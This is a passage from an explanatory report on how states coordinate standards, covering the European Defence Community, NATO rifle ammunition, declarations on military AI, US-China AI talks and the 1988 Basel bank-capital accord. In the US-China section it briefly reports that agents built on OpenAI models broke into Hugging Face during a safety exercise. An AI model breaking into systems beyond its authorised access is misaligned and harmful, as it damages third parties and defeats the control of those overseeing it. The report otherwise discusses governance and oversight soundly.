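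France needed the American troops, so refusing outright was risky. In October the prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army instead. German soldiers would serve in units of 3,000 to 4,000 under an international flag, while France would keep its own contingent together for as long as possible. The plan dismayed Acheson and President Truman. General Eisenhower, soon to command NATO's forces, suspected that the French hoped the plan would be rejected, which would delay German rearmament. For about eighteen months, negotiators in Paris designed the European army while others near Bonn planned a German contribution to NATO of 250,000 men in twelve heavily armoured divisions.

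David Bruce, the American ambassador in Paris, helped change his government's mind in July 1951. He was close to Jean Monnet, the French official who had devised the coal and steel plan and the army plan. Bruce argued that the French would accept German soldiers on equal terms if common institutions protected France, and that a single European force would eliminate unnecessary duplication. A British government statement had predicted in 1950 that a European army would instead duplicate NATO.

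The Americans then changed the plan they had adopted. They persuaded France to accept German units as large as the French ones, and the Germans negotiated away other restrictions. The historian Mourlon-Druol notes that the final treaty let Germany have its own defence ministry and replaced a single commissioner, who would presumably have been French, with a board. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed it on 27 May 1952. The European Defence Community was to have 40 divisions, 14 of them French and 12 German. Britain had already announced that it would not join.

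By then the French foreign ministry was turning against the project. Dwan (1996), in *An Uncommon Community*, uses French, American and British archives to argue that France wanted a leading place in the Western alliance throughout these years. After the treaty was signed, French officials realised with some shock that membership of a supranational body fitted badly with that ambition. From the end of 1952, senior diplomats who opposed the treaty controlled French policy on it.

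### Dulles's threat and the French vote

Eighteen months after the treaty was signed, no French government had put it to a vote. On 14 December 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told NATO ministers in Paris that if the European army failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its basic policy. Time's *Western Europe Strong Words* took this to mean that American forces might leave the Continent. A month earlier Douglas Dillon, the American ambassador in Paris, had advised against such language, warning in a telegram that Armitage quotes that dwelling on the bad results for France could produce resentment and stubbornness.

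Accounts differ on whether Dulles spoke with permission. Dwan finds that Eisenhower had approved a draft of the speech. Armitage writes that the speech upset Eisenhower, because the administration had agreed that only the president would speak publicly about the troops.

The French reaction was much as Dillon had feared. Time reported that "brutal" was the favourite word in the headlines, and even the friendly *Le Figaro* called the warning clumsy. Supporters of the treaty said that Dulles had done their cause great harm, according to *U.S. Warning on E.D.C*, a newspaper dispatch from Paris on Papers Past. Dwan adds that opponents could now call the project an American diktat, although France had proposed it.

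The threat was also hard to believe. Dwan shows that American officials were assuring the allies at the time that they did not intend to cut the striking power available to help Europe. The officials also thought that no suitable alternative to the treaty existed, which gave them a strong reason to keep trying to win France over. They accepted a further delay until after a conference with the Soviet Union, and offered a declaration of American support if the French government promised a vote soon afterwards. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records that planners had been studying alternatives, including German membership of NATO, since the autumn of 1952, which qualifies Armitage's claim that Eisenhower had no fallback plan.

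Congress added a more specific penalty, the Richards Amendment, which barred military aid to members of the planned community that had not ratified the treaty. Britain, which had never signed, could still receive full aid, so a country that signed and then delayed was worse off than one that had refused from the start. But France had bargaining power too. By the spring of 1954 the United States was paying about 75% of the cost of the French war in Indochina and did not want to waste the investment. American officials also worried that pushing too hard would bring down a French government that supported the treaty and lead to a less friendly one.

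The government fell anyway, after a military defeat in Indochina. In August the new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other signatories to make the army less supranational, and they refused. He declined to stake his government on ratification. As CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* recounts, the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 on 30 August 1954 to postpone discussion, which in effect rejected the treaty. The motion would have failed if 28 members of the majority had voted against it.

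Armitage writes that Dulles's speech seems to have backfired, but also concludes that French domestic politics was too powerful for the United States to overcome. More evidence supports the second judgement. Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the rejection, and the American threat isn't among them. Fear of war had eased after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice. The 1951 elections had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed a European army. And the treaty no longer contained the restrictions on Germany that had made the original plan attractive. All three predated Dulles's speech, as did the foreign ministry's hostility.

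The day after the vote, Dillon (1954) wrote in *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State* that a major factor was a nationalist reaction to the attitude of France's partners at the August talks, as Mendès France had described it to the Assembly. Pressure may well have lost the treaty votes, but the pressure Dillon blamed came from the other signatories and was much more recent than Dulles's speech. Dillon had warned against threats, so he had reason to mention the speech if he thought it had been decisive, although he may have been tactful because he was writing to Dulles's own department. He also pointed out that, even if the Assembly had approved the treaty, it would still have faced the upper house, a second reading and a possible constitutional challenge.

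Even without the threat, France would therefore probably have rejected the treaty or left it unratified. The speech clearly failed to win over the Assembly, and it may have turned a narrow defeat into a clear one. According to Dwan, the confrontations of December 1953 also spurred the French foreign ministry to prepare alternatives at last, and its diplomats drew them up within weeks. One was a looser European defence organisation, possibly based on the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 alliance of Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

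After France voted down the European army treaty, Dulles said in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* that France had obliged the United States to reappraise its policies, but American troops stayed in Europe. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, toured the European capitals in September 1954. In October, the governments agreed to replace the planned army by bringing West Germany and Italy into the Brussels Treaty, which became the Western European Union. Britain promised to keep troops on the Continent. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and regained its sovereignty. Mourlon-Druol considers this much more than the rejected treaty would have given it.

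In 1954 France accepted something close to what it had refused in 1950, but with Britain committed to the defence of the Continent and without a supranational army. France's outside option turned out far better than Dulles had claimed. The Americans lacked what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because a European army without France made little sense and Germany could not enter NATO without French consent. They eventually got their German divisions, but lost four years to a plan that most of them had originally disliked.

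### Two changes of rifle ammunition

Soldiers who use the same cartridge can share supplies, so choosing a cartridge resembles the choice between formats X and Y. Britain and the United States preferred different ones. British designers had concluded from the war that infantrymen seldom fired at long range, so they developed a light 7 mm cartridge and a compact rifle, the EM-2, to fire it. The US Army insisted on a more powerful 7.62 mm round. Britain's Labour government adopted the EM-2 in 1951, but Winston Churchill's government reversed the decision soon afterwards so that NATO could have a common cartridge. By then, the factories had made only 59 of the rifles.

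NATO adopted the American round in 1954. Britain and several other allies bought Belgian-designed rifles to fire it, while the US Army chose an American rifle, the M14. The allies at least shared the same ammunition, and for a few years the arrangement worked as intended.

During the Vietnam War, the United States accepted the British argument for a lighter round and took it further, giving its soldiers the M16, which fired a much smaller 5.56 mm round. American officers had objected that the British cartridge was too weak, but the new American one was less powerful still. It produced about 1,750 joules at the muzzle, compared with about 2,200 to 2,700 for the British cartridge, depending on the load, and roughly 3,500 for the 7.62 mm round.

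The allies could keep rifles whose ammunition American infantrymen no longer used, or pay to change again. Most kept them until the 1980s. Britain tried again to get its own cartridge accepted, entering a 4.85 mm design in NATO trials in the late 1970s. NATO instead made 5.56 mm its second standard rifle calibre in 1980, and Britain converted its new rifle, the SA80, to fire it. Soldiers began receiving the SA80 in 1985. Manufacturers made about 350,000 of the main version, which would come to about £455 million at the 2015 quoted price of £1,300 each. That is an upper limit on what the American change of calibre cost Britain in rifles, since the old ones were thirty years old and would have needed replacing eventually. The figure excludes ammunition, training and two abandoned cartridge designs.

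The Americans also had to adapt. NATO chose the SS109, a Belgian bullet heavier than the American one, and existing M16 barrels did not spin it fast enough to keep it stable, so the US Army bought a new version of the rifle. But the Belgians had built their round on the American cartridge case, so a small ally had improved a standard whose main dimensions the United States had already set.

Unlike A in the coordination game, the United States never bound itself to the standard it had chosen. Its army was large enough to have its own cartridge made cheaply, so it lost little by leaving the common standard. Allies that had equipped themselves to match it had to pay to match it again. A follower that expects this has good reason to ask a dominant actor to promise notice of any change, or help paying for it, before adopting that actor's standard. A small AI developer that rebuilds its testing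 around a larger rival's methods could face the same problem.

### What duplication cost the alliance

Ammunition was one of the easier things to standardise. By the 1970s the allies used many types of larger weapons, while Warsaw Pact armies used mostly Soviet designs. Fast's *The Politics of Weapons Standardization in NATO* explains that common weapons appealed at the time because they promised more military power at the same or even lower cost.

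The best-known estimate of the waste is by Callaghan (1974), in *U.S./European Economic Cooperation in Military and Civil Technology*, a study for the State Department. Callaghan found four types of main battle tank in eight allied armies, and thirteen types of close-range anti-tank weapon in twelve. The navies had about 100 types of ship of destroyer size or larger, carrying 36 types of radar. NATO had standardised its aviation fuel but not the nozzles that pump it, so an aircraft that landed at an ally's airfield might be unable to refuel. A British air commander told Parliament that the force could be two or three times more effective if aircraft could rearm at one another's bases after an attack.

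Nobody recorded what all this cost, so Callaghan took the known spending on conventional forces and guessed what share of it was wasted.

| Type of spending | What Callaghan counted as waste | Waste per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | All of Europe's $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Buying weapons | 10% of America's $12 billion and 25% of Europe's $7 billion | $2.95 billion |
| Supply and maintenance | 10% of America's $4 billion direct costs in Europe and 15% of Europe's $35 billion spending on conventional forces | $5.65 billion |
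| Total | | $11.2 billion |

Callaghan rounded the total down to "more than $10 billion" and thought better data might support $15 to $20 billion. But the percentages are judgements, and some are debatable. Counting all European research as waste assumes that a second design never yields a better weapon or reveals a fault in the first. If half of that research was worth having, the total falls to $9.9 billion. Callaghan also describes the waste as about 40% of the $27 billion the allies spent each year on developing and buying weapons, but about half of the waste is in supply and maintenance, which the $27 billion doesn't include. The waste in development and purchasing alone is about 21% of that spending.

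Estimates for Europe have remained rough. IAI (2013), a report from an Italian research institute, cites figures of up to €120 billion a year for the cost of Europe's failure to integrate its defence, but warns that many of the factors are confidential or impossible to calculate. European Union governments spent somewhat less than €200 billion a year on defence at the time, so the highest figure implies that more than half of that spending was wasted, which is difficult to believe. The figure also can't be compared directly with Callaghan's total, which includes American spending. Both figures are stronger evidence that duplication was expensive than of the amount it cost.

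Many Europeans have objected that a common weapon usually means an American one. Callaghan largely agreed. He thought it far more realistic for the allies to standardise by buying from one another than by all buying from a single country. At that point the only European weapon system the United States had bought was the Harrier jet, so the European allies earned too little from arms sales to America to pay for American arms. Buying American would also have meant losing jobs and the ability to design their own weapons, and depending on the United States for spare parts and for permission to resell what they bought.

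The American arms industry, however, stood to gain directly. When the US Air Force halved production of its F-15 fighter to six a month, the price of each rose from $8.5 million to $11 million. The Air Force secretary told the Senate that foreign orders for another six a month would have prevented the increase. An ally that bought the F-15 would have reduced both duplication and the Pentagon's costs, so the United States had a financial interest in its appeals for efficiency.

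Callaghan's model was the arrangement between the United States and Canada. In 1941 each country agreed to buy between $200 million and $300 million of military equipment from the other within a year, and to make what it was best able to produce. By 1974 nearly 90% of their equipment was standardised. Canada got guaranteed business in return but accepted a permanent role as a junior supplier, which Callaghan was sure Europe would never do. The Warsaw Pact had standardised even more thoroughly by using Soviet designs, which its members were in no position to refuse.

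European governments have since tried to reduce duplication without relying on an American supplier. In May 2025 the European Union created SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans, mainly for joint arms purchases. No more than 35% of the cost of a weapon's components may come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries. If governments use the loans as intended, European forces will have more equipment in common, though perhaps less with American forces.

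## Declarations on military AI between states

During the Cold War, the United States asked its allies to merge their armies and replace their rifles. On military AI it has asked for much less, mainly that governments endorse a set of principles, and more than fifty did so within about a year. The United States stopped endorsing such declarations after a change of administration in 2025, and by late 2026 it was discussing AI risks with China instead.

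### An American text for other armies

The State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* reported that the department described it as "a series of non-legally binding guidelines". A government that endorses the declaration states an intention that no court or inspector can enforce.

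The version that other governments endorsed contains ten measures. According to a summary by Potomac Officers Club, an American network for defence contractors, armies should review their AI systems, obey the laws of war, supervise development, reduce bias and train users. Each system should have well-defined uses, and testers should be able to audit it. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the central commitment to keep military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". That phrase does not specify whether somebody must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

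The United States relied mostly on example. The Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons in early 2023, so the United States was asking others to accept principles close to its existing policy. The U.S. State Department (2023) also offered endorsing states small rewards, promising continued talks, expert exchanges and help building capacity. A government that refused gave up little else, so staying out was almost as good an option as before.

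*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. The total had reached 54 by the following March, when the State Department convened the endorsing states. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries, so at least six countries attended without having endorsed the declaration. Three working groups were planned at the meeting, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States sharing the chairs.

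The November list included Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as well as Iceland, which has no standing army. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were not on it. The declaration therefore attracted mainly states that already cooperated with the American military or had little military AI to restrain.

This roughly matches the predictions of the two basic games. Allies whose forces operate together gain from testing their systems in similar ways, much as developers gain from sharing a format. Rivals are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because an army that delays a weapon for testing may face a rival that does not. The declaration contained no penalty that could change a rival's choice.

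### Three summits

The Hague summit also produced its own text, separate from Washington's. The Netherlands started the summit series, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two summits. The endorsement figures below come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, except for the first and last counts at A Coruña.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
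|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 40 three weeks later, 45 by the summer | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters dispatch from A Coruña, reports that China joined neither of the earlier texts. But it gives both texts the title of the Seoul document, so it probably conflates the two summits.

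Of the 85 governments that attended at A Coruña, 35 endorsed the document before they left. Others joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsements, still well below the total at Seoul.

The change of administration is a likelier explanation for the United States staying out than the content of the document, though neither the US government's reasons nor China's are clear. Like the American declaration, the document's 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, and robust testing and training. They add that states should share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where this is consistent with their national security.

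The American absence may have discouraged other states from signing. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). The lists of endorsing states partly fit this account. Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia, all members of NATO, endorsed the American declaration in 2023 but are missing from Spain's list, though some small foreign ministries may just not have got round to it. Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan and the Philippines, however, endorsed the Spanish text and were not among the 47 states that had endorsed the American declaration by November 2023.

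### The refusal in Paris, and the case for a treaty

The United States had refused to sign a broader statement on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, a year before A Coruña. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement, which was about making AI inclusive and sustainable. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused to sign, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security.

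The Paris statement attracted about as many signatures as the Seoul blueprint, although the United States had endorsed only the blueprint. A dominant state's refusal is therefore not enough to stop other states from signing. At A Coruña, both leading military powers declined to sign, and the subject was war. Many European governments depend on American military protection, so they had more reason to avoid publicly disagreeing with Washington there than over a general statement about AI. This explanation is a guess, because there have been only a handful of summits, all on different texts.

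The remaining signatories mainly lost the prospect of restraining the strongest armies. Unlike the allies that had bought rifles to fire the American round, they had bought nothing to comply with the declarations and could keep testing their systems as before.

Some governments think declarations are the wrong instrument. A week after the Hague summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, later asked states to conclude one by 2026. Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica are missing from Spain's list, perhaps because they fear that a declaration will become a substitute for a treaty. But a government can support both approaches, as Austria has by sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and agreeing to help chair the American working groups.

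A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the UN has little power to make them join. Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that the UN's practice of seeking consensus tends to reduce texts to what the least willing member will accept. A declaration avoids this weak-link problem by leaving out unwilling states, but this means the most important armies can be missing from it.

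### What endorsement shows about conduct

Evidence that these texts changed how armies behave would be a directive, purchasing rule or test procedure that a defence ministry adopted because of them. In its announcements, the United States measured progress by the number of endorsers, participants and working groups, which does not show that any army buys or tests anything differently. The Pentagon's directive came before the declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused it.

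The later documents suggest that much of the work had not been done. In the A Coruña text, REAIM (2026) participants said the time had come "to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles they had endorsed in 2023 and 2024. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, named the same task as a priority. Governments would probably not need to call for first steps if most of them had already taken them. This evidence is indirect, though, and some armies may have changed their procedures without announcing it.

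This may not all be nominal acceptance, because some endorsers probably met the principles already and others have no military AI to apply them to. A defence ministry has much more direct influence over its suppliers than a declaration gives it over other armies. The Pentagon, for example, has demanded that suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models.

Because the texts are so similar, a state can satisfy several of them with one national policy, so duplication requires little beyond diplomats' time. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends such overlap, arguing that parallel efforts act as natural experiments and that the rest can continue when one fails. The American declaration and REAIM support the point about continuity, since the Spanish summit went ahead after Washington had lost interest. But they teach little as experiments,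 because nobody measures their results.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Kerry and colleagues also argue that guardrails for military AI depend on the United States and China, because a broader consensus is impossible until the two agree. Neither can pressure the other the way it might pressure a small ally. Chatham House adds that each has its own reason to avoid enforceable rules. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept treaty limits. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

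The United States and China have agreed on restraint where it requires them to give up little. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise was easy to make because neither had an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine, but an outsider would find it very difficult to check.

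The next step was a first dialogue on AI between Chinese and American officials, held in September 2026 during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

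The United States and China did not settle on a name for their dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted that China's foreign ministry nevertheless announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". Unlike two developers with incompatible formats, the governments lose almost nothing by keeping their own names, because everybody knows that both names refer to the same meetings.

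A disagreement over what counts as an incident would matter much more. In July 2026 hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents like these entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for a channel to work, each government would first need domestic rules that make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

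Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar details in mind. One told Yuyuan Tantian, for its Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that there had been little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary proposed that the two sides first agree on how to grade AI risks, then set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what the consequences would be for not reporting them. That would come much closer to a shared safety standard than any of the military declarations, because once an incident became public, each side could at least check whether it had received a warning.

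On the American side, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would not commit either country to using them, but it could let their laboratories find out which tests they already have in common.

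Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons.

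The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's report. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. A commander who approved an operation but left the choice of targets to software could claim to have kept the promise.

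In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. Bessent insisted that competition with China would not affect the understanding on military AI. The restrictions were meant to preserve an American lead, and nothing suggests that Washington offered to relax them in return for safety commitments. China's access to chips therefore did not depend on whether it accepted an American standard.

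It is unclear whether the formal exchange due in November took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming and argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen touched on AI, but it was not the technical meeting agreed in September.

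### European hopes after the American elections

The European Union wants a wider agreement than either the REAIM texts or the talks with China. It renewed its push for a global pact on AI after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hoped a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw working with Congress as an opportunity but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

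The elections changed too little to fulfil this hope. Congress can pass laws for American developers and hold hearings, but the president negotiates international agreements, and a treaty also needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In Shenzhen, after the elections, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China is friendlier to international governance in public. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, but that does not mean it accepts inspections.

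Europe also has less leverage than the United States and China, whose cooperation it needs. Chatham House argues that having few frontier developers weakens Europe's standing, and that many other governments care more about access to AI than about rules for it. A country that depends on American or Chinese models has little to gain from a European pact that might annoy its supplier. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. Virkkunen cites the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of incident that crosses borders and will probably happen again. So far it has led to an agreement to communicate about incidents, but not to a common rule for preventing them.

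## The 1988 Basel rules on bank capital

Bank supervisors have agreed on a common safety rule for private firms that compete across borders, which governments have not yet done for AI. In July 1988, supervisors from twelve countries met in Basel, Switzerland, and set a minimum level of capital for international banks. Their committee had worked on the subject for several years, but it reached agreement only after the United States and Britain had settled on a standard of their own, which foreign banks could not easily ignore if they wanted to do business in New York and London.

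### What the ratio measures

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is mainly what shareholders have paid in and the profits it has kept. If borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first, and depositors' money is at risk only when the capital runs out. Shareholders often prefer to keep capital low, because the same profit is then a higher return on their investment. They also don't bear the whole cost if the bank fails, because governments usually rescue depositors.

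The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (Basle is an older spelling of Basel) set out the accord in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). The accord compares a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, which are the total after multiplying each asset's value by a weight between 0 and 100%, based on how risky that type of asset is. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary bank.

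| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | $200 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to rich-country banks | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Home mortgages | $300 million | 50% | $150 million |
| Loans to companies | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $570 million |

The bank needs capital of at least 8% of $570 million, or $45.6 million. At least half of that must be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest can be supplementary capital, such as some kinds of long-term debt.

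Suppose the bank has only $40 million in capital, a ratio of 7%. To reach 8%, it can raise another $5.6 million from investors, or it can let $70 million of company loans expire and buy government bonds with the money. The second option needs no new capital because it cuts the bank's risk-weighted assets to $500 million.

### From Congress to the Bank of England

The pressure began in Washington. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, says that the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, and that these countries then could not service the loans. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend more to such countries, and asked Congress to contribute $8.4 billion. Congress agreed, but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business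 to foreign rivals, particularly Japanese ones, so Congress tied the higher requirement to an international agreement.

Their complaint had some basis. If shareholders expect a return of 15% and depositors 5%, a bank that funds 8% of a loan with capital pays 5.8% for the money. A rival that needs only 4% capital pays 5.4%, so it can offer the same loan at a lower rate.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, instead traces the American move to the savings and loan crisis, in which many domestic mortgage lenders failed. Oatley's explanation fits the result better, because those failures gave Congress little reason to care how much capital Japanese banks held.

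Other governments had an incentive not to tighten their rules, because a country that did so alone risked losing business to the rest. Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals For International Convergence* quotes a description of this problem as "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation". The members of the Basel Committee, which had existed since 1974, also disagreed about what counted as capital. Each country's banks had their own mixture of shares, reserves and long-term debt, so any definition would make some countries' banks look weaker.

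In January 1987 the American and British authorities went ahead without the others. According to Simmons, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common definition of capital, risk weights for each class of asset, and a formula for each bank's requirement. The agreement also covered commitments that don't appear among a bank's assets, such as guarantees.

The two central banks could apply pressure without open threats. If they judged foreign banks by the new standard, a bank that fell short could find it harder to operate or expand in New York and London, the two main centres of international finance. Simmons reports that, by some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the framework with minor changes because they feared their banks might not meet the standards there. When Simmons wrote, about 85% of the world's currency trades involved the dollar, and London had more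 than 550 international banks. Because the two countries acted together, a bank that disliked the rules in one centre could no longer escape them by moving business to the other.

After intense negotiations, the central bankers of the Group of Ten (eleven rich countries, despite the name) adopted guidelines based on the same approach in December 1987. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, conclude that agreement came only after the United States had used its financial market power to eliminate the regulatory status quo, which is a clear instance of go-it-alone power. The dates support their conclusion, since the committee had a common proposal within eleven months of the American–British agreement, after years of slow talks.

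### What the other countries got

The concession that mattered most to Japan concerned unrecorded gains on shares. Japanese banks held large amounts of other companies' shares, which they recorded at the price they had paid. The accord lets banks with such holdings count 45% of the unrecorded gain as supplementary capital, though it doesn't name Japan. A bank that had paid ¥100 billion for shares now worth ¥300 billion could therefore add ¥90 billion, provided its supplementary capital did not exceed its core capital.

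This made the standard easier to meet but less reliable. If the shares fell to ¥200 billion, the bank would lose ¥45 billion of capital, enough to support more than ¥560 billion of company loans. The concession thus made the amount Japanese banks could lend depend on the Tokyo stock market, which fell steeply from 1990.

Other countries got smaller allowances. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States could each count as capital certain local securities that mixed features of debt and shares. All banks had to reach 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992. The lower weight for mortgages originally covered only owner-occupied homes, according to the Basle Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*. The committee extended it to rented homes because few people owned their homes in some member countries.

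However, the committee refused to loosen the basic definition of capital and rejected a proposal to count hidden gains on banks' own buildings. One member thought that only core capital should count and said it would keep pressing for this. So not every country that accepted the American–British framework had wanted a weaker rule.

The prospect of exclusion brought Japan and the large European countries to an agreement, and the concessions made it easier for them to accept. The accord was not law, so each government had to impose it on its own banks. *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* records that four American agencies finalised their rules in 1989. Compliance was compulsory for the banks from then on, even though their governments had coordinated voluntarily.

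### A shared danger or a bill for foreign rivals

Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, argues that supervisors shared a problem because banks had developed new instruments and practices that made national regulation largely ineffective for global banks. Governments began joint talks as they learned more about the risks. In Kapstein's account, the United States and Britain provided the leadership the group needed, much like Kindleberger's stabilising country.

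Oatley and Nabors doubt that joint gains explain the accord. They argue that politicians propose international institutions to solve problems at home, and sometimes design them to redistribute from one group to another. Congress wanted safer banks without making American banks less competitive, and a common minimum capital requirement put some of the cost on foreigners. Gadinis makes a similar but more general argument that the United States promotes common rules where financial business is spread across many countries, because those rules remove its competitors' advantages everywhere.

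Simmons cites Kapstein's report that Japan, Germany and France feared for their banks' standing in New York and London, so the leader in Kapstein's account was also applying pressure. Both sides therefore see pressure, but they disagree about whether the countries that gave way were better off than if nobody had set a standard.

Kapstein is right that the danger was shared. Simmons notes that claims on other banks averaged about 58% of banks' total assets between 1983 and 1997 in the countries that reported the figures, so one failure could spread quickly. By the end of 1993, the Group of Ten's international banks held more capital than the minimum, often much more. Banks that saw the rule purely as a cost would have had less reason to exceed it, although some may have wanted a margin in case of losses.

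But a shared danger had existed for years without producing a common rule, and Oatley and Nabors better explain why one appeared when it did. The accord's two stated aims also included reducing "competitive inequality", along with making the banking system sounder. The evidence that costs moved abroad is weaker, because while share prices in Tokyo were high, the concession on hidden gains let Japanese banks meet much of the requirement without raising new money.

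### When others copy the dominant regulator

Simmons predicts when a dominant regulator will have to pressure other countries by asking whether they gain from copying its rule and whether their refusal harms the regulator.

| | Refusal harms the dominant regulator | Refusal does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Market pressure spreads the rule, and an international body advises (bank capital) | Market pressure spreads the rule with little help (company accounts) |
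| **Others lose by copying** | Political pressure is necessary, often through a body that monitors and punishes (money laundering) | A common rule is unlikely |

Accounting rules show that a dominant regulator sometimes has to do very little. The United States required foreign companies listed on its stock exchanges to report under American rules. When Daimler-Benz did so, its 1993 profit of DM615 million became a loss of DM1.8 billion. Many European companies adopted American or international rules anyway because they wanted access to investors. The United States lost little if other companies did not adopt them.

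Rules against money laundering needed much more pressure. A country that keeps bank accounts secret attracts more money when other countries stop doing so, which gives it a reason to hold out. Congress passed a law that let the president shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the American payment-clearing system. The law achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and Americans feared retaliation. In 1989 rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws and publicly names countries that fall short. Turkey changed its law under this pressure, but Simmons describes overall progress as hard fought and far from complete.

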